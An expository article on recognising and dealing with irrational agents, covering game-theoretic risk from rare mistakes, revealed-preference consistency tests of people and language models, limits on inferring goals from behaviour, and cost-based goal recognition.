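# Recognising irrational agents and acting well with them

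## What counts as irrational behaviour, and what it costs the other player

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. An agent's result often depends on what other agents do, as when two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. To choose well, each agent needs some idea of what the others will do. The usual starting assumption is that the others are rational, meaning roughly that each will choose whatever best serves its own goals.

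People and machines do not always act rationally. An agent that assumes another is rational can lose a great deal when the assumption is false, or miss a chance to cooperate. It therefore needs to tell from behaviour whether another agent is irrational, and to work out how to act towards one that is. Both tasks depend on what "rational" means, and researchers have used the word in several different senses.

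### Rational action

The classical standard is perfect rationality, which Russell and Subramanian define in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* as acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information the agent has acquired. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, measured by the agent's own goals and weighted by how likely the agent believes each result to be. A perfectly rational agent can still be wrong, because it relies on its own beliefs. For example, a driver who takes the motorway because the radio reported it clear has acted rationally, even if the motorway turns out to be jammed.

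No agent meets this standard outside trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually arrive at what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian point out that a calculatively rational chess program finds the right move, but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Herbert Simon, an economist, proposed bounded rationality as a more realistic account. Real decision-makers have limited time, knowledge and ability to deliberate, so they "satisfice": they decide what result would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. Russell and Subramanian accept that this describes many real agents, but object that it gives no general rule for designing one. Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs instead of single actions. An agent is bounded-optimal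 if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment.

Simon's idea has come back with current AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of their own actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging such an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them. The older standard, perfect rationality, is also still in use. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no single agreed definition of rationality and chose perfect rationality as the standard for their catalogue of irrational behaviour.

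When dealing with another agent, we can call its behaviour irrational if another option open to it would serve its own goals better, given what it knows. A chess move that a program could not have found in the time allowed does not count as open to it.

### Games and the terms for playing them

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a single action or a probability for each of several actions. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates the main terms with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets -1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets -10.

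A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other players. In Chicken, the best response to a driver who is certain to go straight is to swerve. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 0.9, so they crash once in a hundred meetings on average.

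A maximin strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, that strategy is to always swerve, which guarantees at least -1. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by taking another action. A driver who goes straight and crashes gets -10 but would have got -1 by swerving, so the regret is 9.

How much protection an equilibrium offers depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as poker between two people, one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash equilibrium and maximin strategies then coincide, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent, rational or not. A strategy that departs from equilibrium guarantees less. Its exploitability is how much less it earns than the equilibrium guarantee when the opponent plays a best response to it.

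In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and there the guarantee disappears. Ganzfried notes that a player who follows a Nash equilibrium in such a game can end up with an arbitrarily low payoff if the others do not play their part. Chicken is a mixed-motive game. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, sets beside it two others that political scientists have long used to model arms races and similar problems:

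- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with -3. Defection is the best response to anything the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.
- In the Stag Hunt, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A lone cooperator gets 0 and the other player 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

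With these Stag Hunt payoffs, a player who expects the other to cooperate with probability *p* earns 3*p* by cooperating and 1 + *p* by defecting, so cooperating is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Doubt about the other player's rationality can therefore be enough to end cooperation, even when both players want it.

But limits on reasoning do not always make matters worse. When unbounded reasoners play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

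*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) explains that Nash equilibrium is so often the default recommendation, despite these weaknesses, because it is meant for a player who has no information about how the others reason and therefore assumes full rationality. A player who has such information has reason to depart from it.

### Behaviour that only looks irrational

Perceived irrationality is behaviour that looks irrational only because the observer is wrong about the agent's goals, information or view of the game. In Ganzfried's example, a defender has calculated what a successful attack on a site would be worth to the attacker. The attacker may value it differently, so an attack that looks senseless to the defender can be sensible for the attacker.

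Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, list three explanations for an agent that seems less rational than expected. It may be deceiving the observer, it may really be irrational ("mad or drunk"), or it may be weighing costs in a way nobody anticipated. They then look for behaviour an observer can call irrational without knowing the agent's goal.

Their example is a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water is efficient for the potatoes and wasteful for the other two dishes, so it doesn't show whether the cook is rational. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, and getting out the frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup is inefficient for all of them. Formally, one course of action is strictly less rational than another if, for every candidate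 goal, the most efficient way of completing it takes more effort.

The test's result depends on which goals are on the list. If the list also includes making baked potatoes, heating the oven becomes a sensible first step. To rule out such a goal, an observer has to assume something about what the agent could want, since there is a formal proof that behaviour alone does not reveal goals.

Noisy observation is a separate source of error. An agent that did nothing odd can look irrational because a camera misread its movement or a log recorded an action it never took. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, an observer working out what an agent intends should discard false readings but account for irrational actions, because those really happened.

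Whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, counts as irrational depends heavily on the goal used to judge it. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text, but users judge the output by its truth and consistency. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that a false or contradictory answer may therefore be rational by the model's training objective and irrational only by the reader's standards. This is partly convincing, but they also concede that hardly anyone uses these models for prediction alone, and that later training on human ratings changes the objective. If a company uses a model to negotiate a price, the other party will reasonably judge its behaviour by how well it does that task.

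### Four kinds of departure

Random error is the simplest kind of irrational behaviour. The agent knows which option is best and usually takes it, but sometimes picks another by mistake. The standard model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an agent chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity its choices become perfect. In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

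A systematic bias pushes choices the same way each time. A gambler who believes that black is due after a run of reds raises his stake on black, and an observer who knows about the belief can predict the bet. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) shows what happens when an observer overlooks such regularities. In its example, a person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but the person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. When the person walks east, software that assumes only efficient travel rates both destinations about equally likely, while software that has learned from the person's earlier walks infers the workplace.

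In tests on a small simulated grid, the methods that had learned from demonstrations identified the goals of such biased agents almost perfectly, while a method that assumed optimal behaviour did little better than guessing. The set of possible goals was fixed in advance, which makes the task easier than most real ones. The walker in the park is not irrational by the definition above, because the detour takes no extra time and may be pleasant. A harmless preference and a harmful bias can produce the same kind of pattern in observed behaviour.

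An agent reasons shallowly when it thinks few or no steps ahead about what others will do. A shopper who joins the shortest queue without considering that everyone else can see it too is thinking one step less than a shopper who expects the rush and goes elsewhere. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a model in which an agent at each level of reasoning plays a best response to agents at all the lower levels. Whether a shallow choice counts as irrational depends on whether the agent could have thought further in the time it had.

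Some actions that look like random errors are deliberate exploration. Many learning programs take a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action with the best record so far. The random action usually gives a worse immediate result, but it may reveal a better option. An observer who treats it as a mistake will misjudge what the program will do once it has learned enough. Whatever the reason for the random action, the other player still bears the loss it causes.

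### The price of a rare mistake

A small mistake by one player can cause a large loss for the other. In one example game, the row player chooses Risky or Safe, and the column player chooses L or R. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Risky | 2, 1 | -100, 0 |
| Row plays Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The column player earns 1 from L and 0 from R whatever the row player does, so a rational column player always chooses L. Against L, the row player earns 2 from Risky and 1 from Safe. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore Risky and L. It also gives each player the most they can earn in this game, and neither has a motive to hurt the other.

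Now suppose that the column player chooses R with probability *q*, for whatever reason. Safe still earns 1. Risky earns, on average:

2(1 - *q*) - 100*q* = 2 - 102*q*

Safe is better when 2 - 102*q* is less than 1, which means *q* is above 1 in 102, or just under 1%. Regret gives the same threshold. The row player's regret is 1 for playing Safe against L and 101 for playing Risky against R, so Risky is better only if R is more than 101 times rarer than L. When the column player slips, they lose one point and a row player who chose Risky loses 102.

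If the column player follows the Boltzmann model, the probability of R is 1/(1 + e<sup>β</sup>), and Risky is worth playing only if β is above about 4.6. If L were worth only half a point more than R to the column player and β were still 4.6, the chance of R would rise to about 9%, and Risky would lose more than 7 points a round on average. The column player would be as rational as before, but would lose less by choosing R.

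Trembling-hand perfection, an established refinement of Nash equilibrium, allows for mistakes, but only with arbitrarily small probabilities. Risky is still the recommended choice here, because a small enough *q* is always below the threshold. Judging the column player's error rate by observation is also slow. A player who errs at exactly the threshold rate has a 37% chance of playing 100 rounds without a single R. An observer would need about 300 flawless rounds to reject that error rate at the usual 5% level.

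Are real error rates anywhere near 1%? The evidence suggests that they can be well above it. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*

A 2016 paper reports an experiment in which volunteers played two-person games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Harmony game, where cooperating is rational. Many subjects chose the rational action nearly every time, but around 5% or 10%, depending on the game, acted irrationally. If 5% of possible partners always played R, playing Risky against a stranger would lose 3.1 points on average.

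That figure is based on people rather than single moves, and on the assumption that players care only about the game's payoffs. Someone who gives up a payoff to finish ahead of the other player may be doing what they want. This makes no difference to the row player's choice between Risky and Safe, which depends only on the chance of R. But it matters to anyone who hopes to change the behaviour, because explaining the payoffs again will not help a player who already understood them.

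Error rates also change with the payoffs. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a range of games once each. In every game, behaviour fitted the equilibrium prediction well under one set of payoffs but differed greatly from it under another. A good record in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence of how someone will play another version.

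People seem wary of relying on each other's rationality. *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* reports an experiment in which apparently rational subjects were often unwilling to stake their own payoff on the other player's self-interest, even though nearly all the players in the second role did maximise their own payoffs. Whether such caution is excessive depends on the payoffs, because with a threshold of 1 in 102, even a small share of players who don't maximise may be enough to justify it.

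### Opponents and partners

Always playing Safe is the maximin strategy, which has the best guaranteed payoff and suits play against an enemy. It is a poor choice with a partner who errs only once in a thousand rounds, because Safe earns 1 a round and Risky would earn about 1.9. In the Stag Hunt, two maximin players will both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium is one attempt at a compromise between trust and worst-case caution.

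Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's central question is whether methods built for adversaries can be adapted to irrational agents, including partners. They find that work on identifying and dealing with irrational agents is still limited. The techniques for identifying them mostly come from opponent modelling, which means estimating how another agent, whether rival or partner, will act. Many of these techniques need restrictive assumptions about that agent. Research on how to respond has focused on adversarial contests and irrational human users. Less research has been done on how an irrational agent may hinder cooperation and how to cooperate with it anyway.

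The survey suggests that one might treat an irrational agent as a type of opponent and adapt the adversarial methods accordingly. It acknowledges that pure conflict is rare in the real world, and that methods designed for it may not suit a player who wants a cooperative outcome. The survey cites work from as late as 2025, so the gap it describes is fairly recent.

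## What choices alone can show about rationality

An observer often has to judge an agent without knowing what it wants. A shopkeeper sees what customers buy but not why, and a company that negotiates with another firm's software may not know the software's instructions. The observer can still check whether the agent's choices are consistent with one another. If no stable goal could explain all of them, at least one must have been a mistake.

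Economists call this approach revealed preference. If a person buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much as the second. Finding a contradiction in these preferences takes at least two purchases, made at different prices.

### Testing choices for consistency

Economists developed the standard test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), to study consumers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using it to evaluate and train AI systems. The observer records the prices and the agent's purchase on each occasion. Basket A is "directly revealed preferred" to basket B if the agent bought A when B cost no more. Chains of direct preferences also count, so if A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C.

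GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the agent never bought B when A was strictly cheaper. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the basket the agent bought on occasion *t*, and *p<sub>s</sub>* is the prices on occasion *s*, then *p<sub>s</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>* is the cost of that basket at those prices. GARP requires *p<sub>s</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>* to be at least *p<sub>s</sub>* · *x<sub>s</sub>* whenever *x<sub>t</sub>* is revealed preferred to *x<sub>s</sub>*.

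Suppose that on Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the same shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 10 (the purchase) | 8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (the purchase) |

On Monday the shopper paid 10 for the pear-heavy basket when the apple-heavy one cost 8. If more fruit is always better, this shows that the shopper prefers the pear-heavy basket, because the apple-heavy one would have left 2 to spend on extra fruit. On Tuesday the prices were reversed and the shopper paid 10 for the apple-heavy basket, which shows the opposite preference. One of the two purchases was therefore a mistake, but the record doesn't show which.

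In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat published a theorem that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some well-behaved utility function. A utility function gives each basket a number for how much the agent values it. A well-behaved one has no sudden jumps, rises with more of any good, and gives a mixture of two baskets a number at least as high as the average of their separate numbers. The theorem makes the test complete in the sense that, as Andrews points out, once an agent's choices pass, no other test of the same data can reject the agent by this standard of rationality.

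Passing GARP shows only that some goal fits the choices. Many different utility functions usually fit equally well, and a goal that fits may still be a terrible one. The agent also need not be weighing up options. For example, a shopper who always spends half the budget on apples and half on pears will pass at any prices, because this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. A dieter who gives in to cake every afternoon is consistent too, though the cake may work against the dieter's own goals.

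### How serious is a violation?

One slip in a long series of choices is enough to fail GARP, so researchers usually also measure the size of the violation. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the largest *e* that removes every contradiction.

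In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 8 when the shopper spent 10. The contradiction remains for any *e* above 0.8 and disappears at 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*

According to a 2023 paper, an agent with a CCEI of *e* chooses as if it had only that fraction of its income. The shopper could have done as well with 8 as with 10.

A second measure, the money pump index, is the share of the agent's spending that a trader could take. On Monday the shopper pays 2 extra for the pear-heavy basket over the apple-heavy one, and on Tuesday pays 2 extra for the reverse. If a trader offered both swaps at those prices, the shopper would end up with the original basket and be 4 poorer. The shopper spent 20 over the two days, so the index is 4/20, or 0.2.

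The two measures can disagree. Suppose that both fruits cost 1.67 on Monday, so that either basket costs 10, and nothing else changes. The choices still violate GARP, because Tuesday's purchase shows a strict preference for a basket that the shopper passed over on Monday. But the CCEI is now 1, the score for perfect consistency, because lowering *e* by any amount removes Monday's comparison. The money pump index is 0.1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget. The money pump index also has a drawback, because it can jump after a tiny change in the agent's choices.

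### When passing means little

Passing a GARP test is only informative if a careless agent would probably have failed. In 1987 Bronars proposed checking this by simulating agents that choose at random among the bundles that use up the budget, and counting how many violate GARP.

Two days of fruit shopping are a very weak test of rationality. A random shopper contradicts himself only if Monday's basket was also affordable on Tuesday and Tuesday's was also affordable on Monday. Each of these has a one-in-three chance, so only one random shopper in nine fails. If prices stayed the same and only the budget changed, every random shopper who spent the whole budget would pass.

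The test is stronger with more goods and with more choices at more varied prices. With only two goods, any cycle of three or more contradictory choices must include two purchases that contradict each other directly. A two-good experiment therefore cannot detect an agent whose preferences conflict only in cycles of three or more.

Knowing something about what the agent values also makes irrationality easier to detect. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, people divide money between two equally likely outcomes. Someone who cares only about money should value 10 in the first outcome and 2 in the second the same as 2 in the first and 10 in the second, so the experiment's version of GARP treats an allocation and its mirror image as equally good. An investor who always bets everything on the first outcome would pass ordinary GARP, but would fail this version if the first outcome ever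 cost more than the second.

### How consistent people are

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested 347 people from a representative US sample. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two goods at random prices, using a method from a 2014 experiment by Choi and co-authors. The two goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The test was strong because 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

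With the standard wording, people's average CCEI was 0.980 for risk, 0.985 for time, 0.967 for sharing with a stranger and 0.963 for food. In earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected, averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, with an overall mean of 0.918. Most people's choices are therefore nearly, but often not perfectly, consistent. Several groups, including Choi and co-authors, have linked the score to differences in occupation, income or wealth. Inconsistent choices could explain this link if they cost people money, but better education could also raise both people's scores and their income or wealth.

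A CCEI measures the size of a contradiction, not how often one occurs, so a score of 0.98 does not mean that someone makes a mistake in 2% of choices. The row player in the earlier game needs to know whether the column player will choose R more than once in 102 rounds, and cannot work that out from a CCEI.

### How consistent language models are

Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. For each kind of good, they ran the set of 25 decisions 100 times. The model's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, higher than people's in every case, and between 81 and 95 of each 100 runs had no violations. The model also bought less of a good when its price rose, more reliably than people did.

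The result did not hold when the task was presented differently. The original instructions gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When the researchers wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, with the same budgets, the average fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.894 for food and 0.698 for sharing. Offering 11 ready-made allocations instead of a free choice lowered the averages to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

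Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model may fall back on an even split, because "50-50" is common in its training text. This can only be part of the explanation, since an agent that always split its points evenly would pass GARP. The model must also have given other answers.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replicated the 2023 study in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They tested two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The replication covered only risk and sharing, and its multiple-choice version had 21 options. The table shows average CCEI scores, with the 2023 results in the top row.

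| Model | Risk, free choice | Risk, multiple choice | Sharing, free choice | Sharing, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.997 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.916 |

The multiple-choice format no longer made much difference to the large models. Putting all 25 decisions in a single prompt also left them almost unchanged, but lowered Qwen's score for risk to 0.739 and Llama's score for sharing to 0.756. Wang and colleagues concentrated on three variations, which did not include the change in price wording, so it is unclear whether that change still affects the large models. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

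In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, given each one's expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All twelve consistently favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their choices were also largely transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. This held in more than 95% of the checks for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, where it held in 86%.

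Presentation still strongly affected the models' choices. When options A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve models favoured one label almost every time. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than both others should not affect the choice between those two, but it often changed the odds of choosing one over the other. The researchers' score for this ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

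Buchanan and Foster argue that such effects change a decision only when the options are nearly equal. They also removed the effect of position before checking transitivity, by showing each pair in both orders and combining the results. That is reasonable for measuring a model's underlying preferences, but a trader who wants to exploit the model can choose the order of the options and has no reason to correct for its effect.

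*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether these inconsistencies are just random error around a stable ranking. If an agent has one ranking and errs at random, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly all the cases tested, which included moral dilemmas. This result is compatible with the high transitivity scores for investments, because those scores depend only on which option a model chooses more often, and the investment choices were simpler.

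It is not always clear what counts as one agent. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, made no difference to its consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced consistency, and recommends keeping the role fixed within each test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A model's high score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it would score under another company's instructions.

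Bets can reveal inconsistent beliefs in much the same way. If an agent gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for each of two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. It then spends 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains. Andrews cites work by Paleka and co-authors that found substantial inconsistencies in language models' forecasts, even among models that reason at length before answering. An agent could also have consistent beliefs and consistent preferences but fail to combine them properly. Andrews found no study that applied a revealed-preference test for this to language models.

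### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

A perfectly consistent record of choices does not reveal what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

An agent's policy is a complete description of its behaviour. A planner produces the policy from a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

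Take a woman who carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it doesn't. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay dry, dislikes carrying things and plans sensibly. But at least three others fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She is a perfect planner, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action her policy prescribes and 0 for any other.
- She is an exactly wrong planner, who always takes the action she wants least. Her reward is -1 for the action her policy prescribes and 0 for any other.
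- She is an indifferent planner, who would behave this way whatever she wanted. Her reward is 0 for everything.

Any explanation can be reversed in the same way. If planner *p* and reward function *R* produce a policy, the reversed planner -*p* and the reversed reward function -*R* produce the same policy, because -*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. For example, the woman may want to get soaked but be very bad at making it happen.

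The indifferent planner fits any reward function, so her behaviour does not rule out any goal. Watching her for longer will not help, because the observer already knows everything she would do. If the observer knew that she was perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments would reveal her reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale.

This matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for some possible reward function.

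### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The explanation with an exactly wrong planner seems more contrived than the one with a woman who wants to stay dry. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps.

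1. Any explanation that fits must contain the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The perfect, exactly wrong and indifferent explanations each need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. They are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to separate what the agent wants from its biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

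Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. The third step is a conjecture. They support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from biases.

Even if the conjecture is false, it follows from the first two steps that a sensible explanation could at best be as simple as the three extreme ones. Reversing an explanation also takes only a few lines of code, so a goal and its opposite are always about equally simple.

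Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the three extreme explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but still allows reversed explanations and mixtures of the three.

### What an observer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot supply. Fairly modest assumptions rule out the extreme explanations. If an agent's goals affect its behaviour, it is not an indifferent planner. If it gets what it wants more often than chance would, it is not an exactly wrong planner. If it cares about results, its goal is not just to perform the actions it performs.

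A man who buys cigarettes every day and says he wants to quit may enjoy smoking more than he admits, or he may really want to quit and be failing. All three assumptions fit both explanations, so they cannot settle difficult cases like this one. A stronger assumption could, but if it is wrong, the observer will be confidently mistaken. For example, an observer who assumes all errors are random will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

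People make these judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must already share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. This seems right, and it is a good reason to use human judgement when the agent is human. But the paper also cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Human assumptions are also a doubtful guide to artificial agents, which may behave in ways few people would expect of an investor, such as choosing between identical investments by their labels.

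Evidence from inside the agent is more promising. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish rational behaviour from rational reasoning, and note that behaviour is easier to observe. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she is a computer program, her code can show which. Two versions of the program would both call in this hand, but for opposite reasons. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half.

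Reading code this way depends on knowing what its parts stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" may measure something else, and a human brain has no labels. Watching Alice play more poker hands would help in practice, but only because the observer already assumes something about what poker players want.

Not all internal data is evidence of this kind. For the models whose inner workings are public, Buchanan and Foster read the scores that a model gave to "A" and "B" just before it answered, and treated them as a direct measure of its preferences. These scores determine how often the model picks each letter, which the researchers estimated for the other models from repeated answers, so the scores are a more precise record of behaviour. Treating them as preferences assumes that the model values whatever makes it more likely to pick an option. The researchers made a sensible exception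 for the option's position, which they treated as a bias, but that exception is a normative assumption.

Asking the agent what it wants raises a similar problem. An answer is another action, and the observer needs a reason to think the agent knows its goals and reports them accurately.

### Why both results hold

GARP can show that a shopper made a mistake, yet according to Armstrong and Mindermann any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Both results can hold because they allow for different goals. GARP assumes that a basket of 2 apples and 4 pears is worth the same on Monday as on Tuesday, and that more fruit is better. Armstrong and Mindermann let the reward depend on the situation, so the shopper may want more pears on Monday and more apples on Tuesday, in which case neither purchase was a mistake.

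Sometimes that is the true explanation. The shopper may have had guests on Monday who love pears, or may take a high price as a sign of quality. Experimenters reduce such doubts by using points or money as the goods and asking for all the decisions in one session. Someone observing real purchases over several months has much less control over what changes between them.

The test with the cook in the previous section works on the same principle. Heating the oven was irrational only because it helped with none of the dishes on the observer's list. GARP's list is much longer, since it includes every stable goal for which more of each good is better, but a violation still means only that no goal on the list fits the agent's choices. Once the observer has fixed the options and what the agent could value in them, behaviour can settle whether the agent is consistent.

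Choices alone do not reveal an agent's goal. An agent that passes GARP may be maximising a utility function, or it may be trying to maximise the opposite and failing every time. It may also have a goal that conflicts with the observer's. Passing GARP does mean that no trader could use the choices on record to pump money out of the agent, which is useful to know before relying on it to trade. It does not show whether the agent would make a good partner. To judge that, an observer has to estimate what the agent wants, which requires an assumption about how the agent makes mistakes, such as Boltzmann rationality.

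## Estimating an agent's goal and its degree of rationality together

A pedestrian who turns away from the station may have taken a wrong turn or may be going somewhere else. An observer could tell whether the turn was a mistake by knowing her destination, or could rule out the station by knowing that she never made mistakes. An observer who knows neither has to estimate her destination and how prone she is to mistakes at the same time.

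Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out estimating both an agent's goal and its degree of rationality from behaviour alone, so the observer has to start with a list of possible goals and a model of how the agent makes mistakes. Most of the methods below use a similar list of goals but differ in how they model mistakes.

### Inferring a goal from the cost of a detour

Goal recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions. Older systems compare those actions with a library of stored plans. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes an alternative by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, who use planning software to calculate the cost of reaching each goal.

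Ramírez and Geffner's first version, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the agent's actions so far fitted a lowest-cost plan for it, so a single unnecessary step ruled the goal out. Their 2010 version gives each goal a probability. For each goal, the software finds the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions and subtracts the cost of the best plan that leaves them out. A smaller difference makes the goal more likely. Masters and Sardina proved that subtracting the cost of the best plan overall, which is easier to compute, gives the same result in all but one special case.

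If *d* is the cost difference for a goal, the goal's score is:

1/(1 + e<sup>β*d*</sup>)

Dividing each score by the sum of all scores turns them into probabilities. The rationality parameter β controls how much a detour counts against a goal. As β approaches zero, all goals become equally likely. Ramírez's code sets β to 1.

Suppose a traveller enters an airport 10 minutes from Gate A and 20 minutes from Gate B. She sets off towards Gate A. Counting the time she has already walked, she can still reach Gate A in 10 minutes, but reaching Gate B would now take 24. The cost differences are 0 and 4, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.018, and the probability that she is heading for Gate A is 96.5%.

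The time she has already spent walking adds the same amount to the total for both gates. So for an agent moving around a map, the ranking of the goals depends only on where it started and where it is now. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could therefore check a few well-chosen places instead of tracking people all over the terminal. The rest of the route still shows how efficiently the traveller is walking.

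### Why wandering can make the observer more confident

Now suppose the traveller walks in a circle for two minutes before carrying on. The circle brings her no closer to either gate, so the observer should become less sure of her goal. But Ramírez and Geffner's formula now gives Gate A a probability of 98.0%, up from 96.5%. In their paper on irrational agents, Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal's probability always rises when a detour lengthens the route to every goal by the same amount, however small.

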